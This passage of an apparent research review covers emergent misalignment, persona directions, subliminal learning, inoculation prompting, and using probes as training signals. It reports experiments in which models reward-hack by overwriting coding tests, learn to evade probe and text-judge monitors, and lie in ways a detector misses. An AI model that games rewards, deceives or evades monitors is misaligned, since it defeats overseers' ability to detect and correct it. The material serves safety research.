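Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most during fine-tuning on bad data and steered the original model with each. The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

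They propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious one lowers the loss by making the bad training answers more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they steered single features, up to 62 percent of answers were misaligned. The web documents most closely connected with those features included recurring stories about villains and domination.

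Steering a model that has not been fine-tuned shows that a direction can cause misalignment. To test whether fine-tuning uses that direction, researchers remove it from the fine-tuned model. Drake and Eberstadt did this to a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction while it wrote answers cut misalignment from 21 to 10 percent. Removing a random direction left misalignment near 22 percent, and removing the insecure-code model's persona direction did not help either.

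Nadaf removed the persona during training as well. To find it, he had an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read the same response after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Because the response was identical, the differences in activations reflected the supposed speaker. He used these differences to define a small subspace, which he tested in several ways.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
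|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad data | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the model that had no bad training | up to 45.4% |

Removing the subspace only from the finished model cut misalignment by about a third, so the persona seems to matter more while the model is learning to misbehave than afterwards. However, removing the subspace during training also cut the narrow bad behaviour from 90 percent to zero. Giving reckless advice in one field may itself require the reckless persona, so the experiment doesn't show whether the removal stopped the misbehaviour from spreading or stopped the model from learning it at all. Another test blocked weight updates along the same directions and had no effect, with 26.6 percent misaligned compared with 26.7 percent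 in its control. That run trained fewer weight matrices, but it suggests that finding a direction in activations isn't enough to know which weight changes to block.

It is also unclear how far different fine-tuned models share one persona. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 against 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap after rescaling activation space to account for the directions in which activations normally vary most. The cosine between their financial and sports personas fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the largest overlap between any two datasets was 0.27. Their models and methods differed from Nadaf's, but the rescaling alone changed how similar the personas appeared. Replacing the squared distance with a KL divergence can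 also change the result.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds evidence from attention heads. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in three separately trained copies of a small Qwen model, and their activations could partly substitute for one another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on subjectively defined manipulations of the model's internals. The controls with random directions partly answer that objection by showing that the chosen directions are special, but they don't show that "persona" is the right name for them.

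### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Readers can see that the training examples in emergent misalignment are bad, but they can't see anything wrong with the examples in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

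Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing an origin, and they gave a mathematical reason. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change $\Delta$. On any prompt, their outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small weight changes. If the student learns to match the teacher's outputs under a squared loss, its first update is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is

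$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore cannot move away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the student had started from different weights, $\Delta$ would have no particular meaning for it. The calculation covers only small changes to the weights, so it doesn't directly explain cases where the teacher gets its trait from a prompt. Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear.

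Researchers have reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and some small open models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that related traits tend to transfer together in clusters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank training, which would make it less of a concern for developers who update all the weights.

Reading the training text is not enough to prevent misalignment. Wang and colleagues warn that innocent-looking wrong answers could get past safeguards meant to flag malicious data. In their experiments, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

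Activations can also be used for screening. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits such as malice. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, they found that the shift along such a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with the trait in the model's answers, and they proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets. Wang and colleagues saw their toxic persona feature rise when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. These checks can find only traits for which somebody has a vector or feature.

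### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Persona vectors can also change what training teaches. In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. Kaczér and colleagues compute this vector as the difference between the mean activations for responses to an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt. The loss is still the ordinary token loss. In the medical advice example, suppose the added vector raises the score for reckless answers by 4. Training then has to add only the remaining 1, so $b$ reaches 0.8 instead of 4. Once the developer removes the vector, the model gives reckless advice on 0.5 percent of unrelated questions instead of 12 percent.

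Steering in the opposite direction, away from the persona, means the weights have to raise the score by more during training. If the developer lowers the score by 2, the weights have to raise it by 7, and the rate on unrelated questions reaches 40 percent after the steering stops. When Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the persona while training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 percent in the 7-billion-parameter one. Steering with random vectors did not raise it.

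Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. They used four datasets, which contain insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, and the first three columns below are averages across them. A good remedy should lower the first column without lowering the second, because a customer may have a legitimate use for a narrow skill that looks bad. The algebra problems use familiar symbols with swapped meanings. The mathematics column comes from GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 66.3 percent before training.

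| Remedy | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, trained field | Incoherent, unrelated questions | Swapped algebra | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% | not tested |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
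| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
| Selected safe examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 38.5% | not tested |

Preventative steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, and the model still learned the unusual algebra. In supervised training, its main drawback was that it also weakened the narrow behaviour, except on code. In reinforcement learning, the model learned nothing even at a fifth of the strength in the table, scoring 66.0 percent. This is probably because supervised answers stay the same whatever vector is present, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own answers with the "evil" vector switched on. It is therefore trained in a state that it won't be in afterwards.

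The KL and activation penalties allow a fairly direct comparison of loss sites. Both keep the model close to the original on the training data, the KL penalty through token probabilities and the activation penalty through squared distances in the residual stream. The KL penalty worked but stopped the model from learning the swapped algebra, where the right answers are very unlikely under the original model. The activation penalty had almost no effect, even on the narrow behaviour, so it may have been too weak. The researchers tuned its strength, but much of a plain squared-distance penalty falls on directions that hardly affect the answer.

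Adding selected safe examples to the training data gave the best overall result, without intervening on activations. The researchers mixed in 5 percent ordinary conversations, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. In the medical example, such data would penalise the general change $b$ because they include questions on other subjects. Each result on the four harmful datasets comes from a single run.

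### Removing concepts during training

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted directions instead of adding them. Researchers first look for directions in the activations, using a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions of greatest variation. They then interpret the directions and choose those that represent unwanted concepts. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the chosen directions, the edit during training is

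$$\tilde h = h - UU^\top h$$

Earlier layers can no longer affect later ones through these directions, so strengthening the directions would not lower the token loss. After training, the model runs without the edit. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

Removal resembles steering away from a persona, but it sets the coordinate along the persona direction to zero instead of pushing it below zero, and the model can't compensate by writing more along that direction. Drake and Eberstadt expect removal to work when the persona is only a shortcut to the training task, as with insecure code, and to be less reliable when the task requires openly harmful advice. Nadaf's result fits the second prediction, since removing the persona subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour. The same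 removal left performance on a benign fine-tuning task intact, so the damage seems to fall on tasks that need the removed concept.

Removing the persona after training is less effective. Nadaf tried three kinds of weight edit on finished models, and none removed the misalignment. After one of these edits, the persona vector brought the behaviour back at the same dose as in the unedited model. On Llama-3.3-70B, steering towards honesty while the model answered only reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7 percent to between 20 and 25 percent.

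### Inoculation prompting

A developer can get a similar effect to preventative steering with a sentence of text. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait to every training example, fine-tune as usual, and leave the prompt out after training. In their simplest test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

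The researchers used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced the misalignment that spread from training on insecure code, on reward hacking and on a dataset of odd but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models kept the narrow behaviour and did about as well as other fine-tuned models on general tests of instruction-following. The researchers also saw early signs that inoculation can block subliminal learning.

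Their explanation is that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so the loss puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Tests with other prompts support this: one that described the subtle errors in the code worked, while a placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not. The explanation also accounts for the original educational control, where the users' requests already explained the insecure code.

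Wichers and colleagues published the method at the same time, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), and point out that it is simpler than preventative steering because only the prompt changes. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, inoculation prompting did not interfere with GRPO, but it removed only about 40 percent of the misalignment in their 7-billion-parameter model. It worked better in the 32-billion-parameter one. It can also affect traits that developers want. For example, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made the model learn capitals less well.

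### How the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the model its name in the format of the 90 questions, it called itself Hitler 31 percent of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in nine of ten runs when the model was tested without a system prompt. Restoring the prompt brought the rate close to 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the behavior.

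The problem also affects remedies that rely on good data. GPT-4o, trained on a mix of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversations, gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 percent. In terms of the earlier example, the ordinary conversations suppress the general change $b$ but still let the model learn $w$. The selected safe examples that did well in the comparison could have the same weakness, and a test with standard questions would miss it.

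Training a model on its own text helps somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while teaching it to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, it was misaligned 11.6 percent of the time if it had written the training answers itself and 21.6 percent if another model had. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts closer to the inoculation context in activation space bring back more of the suppressed behaviour, so activations may help developers find the dangerous prompts.

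Gautam and Shah, in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, repair the fault with BCT, using the inoculation prompt as the wrapper. They collect about 200 answers from an inoculated model without the inoculation prompt, then train the model to give those answers when the prompt is present. In three open models trained on reckless sports advice, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 29–40 percent to nearly zero. Training instead on 200 ordinary instructions only partly reduced it.

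The repair also worked on paraphrases and indirect cues, where at most 4 percent of answers remained misaligned. With the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", 11 to 17 percent of answers were still misaligned, but the original models, which had no harmful training, averaged 60 percent with the same prompt.

Gautam and Shah did not measure which useful skills the repair might damage. A reader of their post worried that the model could learn to ignore its system prompt regardless of its content, and they agreed that it might ignore requests for harmful advice without explaining why. They suggested including the model's reasons for refusing in the target answers. Testing the repaired model with harmless but unusual system prompts would show whether it still follows instructions.

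## Probes as a training signal

Persona vectors can flag a bad dataset or steer a model while it trains, but in both cases the loss is still computed on the tokens. A developer can also use a probe as a training signal. The probe turns an activation into a score, which can serve as a loss, as part of a reward, or as a label on preference data.

### Three routes from a probe to the weights

For example, a probe with weights $w = (1, 0)$ and no bias gives a score of $z = 1$ to a harmful reply whose activation is $(1, 3)$. In the first design, the developer differentiates through the probe. The hinge loss $\max(0, 1+z)$ is 2, and its gradient with respect to the activation is $w$, so training pushes the activation towards $(-1, 3)$, where the loss is zero. The reply's tokens are already fixed, so this trains the model to produce different activations on the same text. The model's later replies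 change only if the rest of the network uses the first coordinate to choose words.

In the second design, the score raises or lowers a reward, which the policy gradient uses like a score from any other grader. Suppose a high score lowers the reward, and the model samples one reply that scores 1 and another that scores −1. Training makes the second more likely, but the update contains no information about how to change the activations on either reply.

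In the third design, the probe labels one of two responses as better, and the pair is then used for DPO or to train a reward model.

The model gets a direct gradient towards changed activations only when training differentiates through the probe. Activations can still shift in the other designs, because every weight update changes them and the model gets the same reward for a low probe score whatever caused it. If the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy, the model in training receives an ordinary output-level reward, as with Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy penalty.

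### Differentiating through the probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses probes as the only alignment signal. Its harmfulness experiments start from two models that comply with harmful requests. One is Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developers never trained to refuse, and the other is a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the refusal direction. At each step the model answers 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, and $K$ probes score every token $t$ of the answers at layer 19:

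$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;1+z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The KL term is computed on a separate set of ordinary conversations, so the objective combines an activation-level loss on the model's own answers with a token-level loss on stored answers. With two probes, a token with scores of 0.4 and −0.5 adds 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9 to the sum. The main versions use one linear probe or 16 non-linear ones, fitted to 750 harmful and 750 harmless completions.

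Frozen probes failed in the way described earlier. The loss reached zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every version. The alternative is to refit the probes after each update, using the current model's activations on the same labelled texts. The refitted direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, so the original probe can go badly out of date. Fitting a new probe from scratch at each step gave broadly similar results.

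The table shows harmfulness on 40 held-out requests. The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95 percent of the original average on three capability tests.

| Training | Mistral, direct request | Mistral, adversarial suffix | Mistral, answer started | Llama, direct request | Llama, adversarial suffix | Llama, answer started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
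| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| One frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One refitted probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 16 refitted probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The suffix columns provide little information about robustness, because even before training, both models gave less harmful answers with the suffix than without it. The columns for answers that someone else has started are more informative. DPO with 750 pairs hardly reduced the harm there, as one would expect from shallow alignment, while training with refitted probes, whose loss covers every token of the answer, nearly eliminated it.

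When every method used the same preference pairs on Mistral, training against probes balanced safety and usefulness better than DPO with 500 to 1,000 pairs and about as well with 5,000. The methods differ in the answers they train on as well as in where the loss is applied, since the probe method uses answers the model has just written and DPO uses stored ones. Running DPO on newly written answers would give a closer comparison.

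### What the trained models wrote

At the selected checkpoints with refitted probes, the models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful prompts. Their other safe responses redirected the request, appeared to comply without giving anything usable, or broke down into garbled text like that from models trained with circuit breakers. Garbled text was especially common on Mistral. The models refused at most 6 percent of 250 harmless prompts, but that test may have missed garbled answers.

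The models trained with refitted probes hardly refused, so there was little refusal to remove. Deleting their refusal directions raised their harmfulness by at most 0.07, while the same procedure raised that of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76.

Further training had the opposite result. After three passes over 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary Llama's rose from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrides a small adapter added to a model whose refusals had already been removed. Running DPO on the same stripped model and then repeating the harmless fine-tuning would show whether the probes or the starting point caused the fragility. In either case, a customer who fine-tunes the model on harmless data could remove this safety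 training by accident.

The honesty experiments went better. MASK tests honesty under pressure by first establishing what a model believes and then checking whether it contradicts that belief when a prompt gives it a reason to. Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, stayed consistent 47 percent of the time before training. That rose to 63 percent after training with one linear probe, 70 percent with 16 non-linear probes and 75 percent with 16 linear ones, with little or no loss on the capability tests. When asked for a social media post proving that the Earth is flat, the trained model listed the usual claims and rebutted them. Its answers stayed coherent, perhaps because Qwen could already give an honest answer, whereas the harmfulness experiments used models that almost never refused.

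The researchers trained the probes on a different dataset, in which models lied on instruction, so the gain carried over to a new kind of test. The size of the gain is less certain, because they picked the checkpoint with the best MASK score on the same 100 prompts they used for the reported result, and sampling error on that many prompts is about 5 percentage points. They compared the method with DPO only on harmfulness.

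*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) had tested a simpler version on Gemma-3-1B, fine-tuning it on toxic online comments and adding a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity to the token loss. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22 to 38 percent, while fine-tuning with the probe term raised it to 35. The difference is only three replies on 100 test prompts, from a single run. The weak effect fits the later finding on frozen probes, but it may also be because the token loss was training the model to produce toxic text.

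### Rewards from a frozen copy

The interpretability company Goodfire used probes as a reward to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally takes a person or a model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's activations.

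One probe marks where a factual claim begins and ends, and a second estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and the reward is

$$r = \text{legibility} \times \text{relevance} \times \text{probe score}$$

The original Gemma scores the first two factors from the text. Because the factors are multiplied, a correction that scores well on the probe but is unreadable gets little reward. The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so no gradient can reach the activations they score. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, describes this as "not fighting gradient descent".

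The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent on held-out prompts. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, the trained model avoided 10 by itself, corrected or retracted another 13, and avoided 35 more because it wrote the rest of its answer with earlier corrections in its context. Only about a sixth of the improvement came from the changed policy. The rest depends on running the probes and generating 32 candidate corrections per flagged claim whenever someone uses the model. The original Gemma already reduced hallucinations by about 31 percent when given the monitor and inserted corrections.

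The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, down from 63.6, so its improvement didn't come from saying less. Most capability scores hardly changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent. The monitor still missed 44 percent of the hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42 percent of those the monitor caught. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a systematic error in its judgments would affect both, though the researchers also audited the labels by hand.

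The strongest argument for the method is that the probes extract information that doesn't appear in the model's text. When Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 corrections from the untrained Gemma, selecting among them with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting by Gemma's own written grades. They also estimate that probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for rewards from Gemini with web search.

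### Probe penalties and text judges

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested probes alongside text judges in three environments. Qwen3-4B could cheat by overwriting the tests for its code, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, or padding a biography with invented facts. They ran each setting with ten random seeds. The probes read the model's activations during training, but no gradient passed through them.

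On the coding task, a simple penalty failed whether the monitor was a probe or a text judge. Most runs still ended in cheating, and coding ability was well below that of a model trained without the loophole. Both monitors had been accurate before training, but the models learned to evade them during it. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes worked as well or better, even though they were no more accurate.

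A short calculation shows what a penalty has to achieve. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and a flag subtracts 3. If the monitor is right with probability $a$ and an honest attempt passes with probability $s$, the expected rewards are

$$r_{\text{hack}} = 3.5 - 3a, \qquad r_{\text{honest}} = 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-a)$$

At $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.35$, these are 0.8 and 1.25, the values Wong and colleagues give. The two are equal when $a = 1 - s/2$. A model that solves 20 percent of problems, the starting rate on their hard problem set, needs a monitor with 90 percent accuracy. One that solves 49 percent, the starting rate on their easy set, needs only about 76 percent. Without a monitor, all runs cheated on the hard set, but only 60 percent did on the easy one.

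The formula assumes that a monitor's mistakes stay random, which is not guaranteed with real monitors. Four text judges had similar accuracy before training, yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for models trained with Qwen3 235B. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but when the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and twice as large as the reward for correct code, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, kept the probe's readings stable. However, some runs still cheated, and the change did not help with text judges.

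The researchers then lowered the alarm threshold, added easier problems, used a stronger judge, and dropped the answers that probes flagged. In the medical environment, cheating fell by 22 percentage points with the probe and 23 with the judge, back to the rate of a model trained without the flawed reward. On biographies, the judge reduced cheating by 86 points and the probe by only 9. The paper's ICML conference abstract describes reductions to 0 percent, but the full version's claims are weaker.

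The biography result looks poor compared with Goodfire's, which also concerns hallucination. Goodfire trained its probes on the same kind of text that the model later produced, and rewarded the model for repairing individual claims. Wong and colleagues used probes trained on other data. These caught 68 percent of hallucinations in that data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during the model's training. A probe fitted to cheating from three earlier coding runs suppressed cheating in the same environment, including in runs with new seeds, but developers may rarely have such data before a problem appears.

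### Discounting the reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, use a direction in activation space instead of a trained classifier. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other describing the job done properly, and averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs. In two small models that could overwrite their coding tests, the score along this direction rose with the rate of cheating. Scores along directions for deception and evaluation awareness tracked the cheating rate less closely.

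Their method, Advantage Modification, compares the scores of answers to the same problem. Let $z$ be an answer's distance above the group's average score, in standard deviations. If $z$ is positive, the reward becomes

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

and otherwise it stays the same. GRPO then normalises the rewards as usual. The paper takes the score from the last token of the prompt, but that activation is identical for every answer to one prompt, so the researchers presumably read it from the answers.

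At $\alpha = 2$, the value Wu and Tang chose, their "discount" acts as a penalty. Because $\sigma(z)$ exceeds 0.5 whenever $z$ is positive, every answer with an above-average $z$ gets a negative reward. The reward for a successful cheat with $z = 1$ drops from 3.5 to −1.6. At $\alpha = 1$ it would be 0.9, still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 84 percent at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9 percent at $\alpha = 2$.

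| Training with the loophole open | Phi-4-mini, cheating | Phi-4-mini, problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B, cheating | Llama-3.2-3B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while answering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| $2z$ subtracted from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, formula above | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

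Ordinary training without the loophole reached solve rates of 15.2 and 6.8 percent, so the method recovered most of the lost ability. Wu and Tang did not compare the method with a text judge or a trained probe.

### Labels from a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested the third design in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. In their scenario, cheap labellers prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it, while expensive reviewers can recognise lies. A probe trained on 5 percent of a 65,000-example dataset flags suspicious answers for review. A truthful answer is worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The simulated labellers choose between answers using these values and the Bradley-Terry formula, so they prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time.

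The detector is used only to label the data. DPO trains on the labelled pairs directly, while GRPO uses a reward model trained on them. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately gets an average reward of $2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$. This exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only when $t$ is below one third.

Models trained with GRPO became deceptive long before that. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, Llama-3.1-8B lied in more than 85 percent of its answers, almost always in ways the detector missed. When the detector caught 95 percent of lies, the model lied in 8 percent of its answers. DPO was steadier, with lies in less than 25 percent of answers at realistic detection rates. GRPO trains on fresh answers, which was an advantage in the earlier experiments on forgetting. Here it lets the model discover which answers a flawed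 reward overrates, whereas DPO trains on only one stored pair per question.

A stronger KL penalty also helped. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, it brought GRPO's rate of lying close to zero, because the reference model was mostly honest. But the easiest fix may be to make the detector more sensitive. Letting it flag 1 percent of truthful answers instead of 0.1 percent raised the share of lies it caught from about 68 to 91 percent. Lowering the detection threshold, which helped Wong and colleagues, is the same kind of change.

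These results come from one dataset, in which the conversation always contains the facts needed to expose the lie. They may also be optimistic, because a more accurate reward model generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90 percent of lies, training on stored answers, applying a strong KL penalty towards an honest model, and keeping additional monitors out of training.

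Wehner and Fritz also used probes to label training data for DPO. Training on one probe's labels cut toxic replies from 23 percent to 14 percent, compared with 15 percent for ten probes and 11 percent for a text classifier. The classifier's advantage is unsurprising, since toxicity is visible in the text and the same classifier measured the result.

### The dispute over training on internals

Many safety researchers think developers shouldn't do any of this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He said developers should train on a model's final output, and never on its method or on the tools that reveal the method, because people need those tools to find out that a model is misbehaving. The underlying argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2022, is that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts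 that are harder to detect.

The rule predicts that training against a property makes it harder to read. Several experiments tested this by fitting a new linear probe after training. The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad example above a random good one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Training | New probe after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from refitted harmfulness probes | 0.85–0.90 | 0.88–0.89 before training |
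| Loss from refitted dishonesty probes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 before training |
| Loss from frozen toxicity probes, Wehner and Fritz | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96 after ordinary fine-tuning |
| DPO with labels from one probe, Wehner and Fritz | 0.93 | 0.77 with labels from a text classifier |
| DPO with labels from ten probes, Wehner and Fritz | 0.99 | 0.77 with labels from a text classifier |

These results show that the rule is not absolute. Detectability fell most in the run that obeyed the rule and trained only on text, although that was a single run on a very small model. Goodfire's probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's.

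These tests were not demanding, however. The probe-based losses on harmfulness ran for only 50 steps. The new probes in those experiments classified completions from the dataset, so they show that the model still represents harmful text as harmful when reading it, but they don't show whether a monitor would catch the trained model's own misbehaviour. On MASK, a new probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so an auditor could not have relied on it much even before training.

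Neel Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking comparison, defended research in this area in early 2026. All training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Nanda did worry that refitting probes during training would probably work better but leave representations that no probe can read. Refitting did work better. There is little evidence so far that it makes representations unreadable, although some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step.

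*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) ranks differentiating through a probe as the riskiest design, because shifting one representation is easier than changing a complicated behaviour. It prefers using the probe as a reward, ideally from a frozen copy. It argues that if the probe is accurate, most unflagged answers are good, so training reinforces mostly good answers. The failures with frozen probes support the ranking, but the results with refitted probes do not. The argument for rewards is also weaker than it looks, because it counts answers without considering how much reward each one receives, and the coding experiments showed that a monitor's initial accuracy does not last.

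Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the prohibition for language models trained in the straightforward way, but defends an exception modelled on the brain. People can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so their reward system must respond to their beliefs. In Byrnes's account, that reward changes what they want without directly rewriting the beliefs it responds to. Training would then put less pressure on a detector that read only the beliefs, though Byrnes concedes that it could still reinforce a plan that happens to escape the detector. Language models have no known division of this kind. Using the probe on a frozen copy of the model imitates the division only partly, because the model that acts is no longer the one the probe reads. One proposal in the discussion of the post is to use gradient routing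 so that such rewards update only the weights responsible for goals, if those weights can be identified.

The practical case for Mowshowitz's rule is that a detector kept out of training can serve as a final test. A reply to *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a way to compare this policy with training against the detector. Suppose each newly trained model is aligned with probability 0.6, misaligned and detectable with probability 0.3, and misaligned and undetectable with probability 0.1. A company that discards every model it catches and starts again will end up with an undetected misaligned model with probability $0.1/(1-0.3)$, or about 14 percent. Training against the detector is better only if it leaves a lower chance of undetected misalignment than this. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a realistic model.

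The example also shows that a held-out detector becomes less reliable with repeated use, because each time a company rejects a model and tries again, it selects for models that pass. Keeping a detector out of training also doesn't make it independent of the detector used in training. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one text judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points. A second probe fitted to the same examples could likewise share the first one's weaknesses, so I would hold back a different kind of detector, built from different data.

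Refitting a probe, for training or for an audit, also requires correctly labelled examples. Toxic comments are easy to label, and so are lies that are evident from the conversation. If no reviewer can recognise a kind of deception, there would be no labelled examples of it to fit the new probe to.
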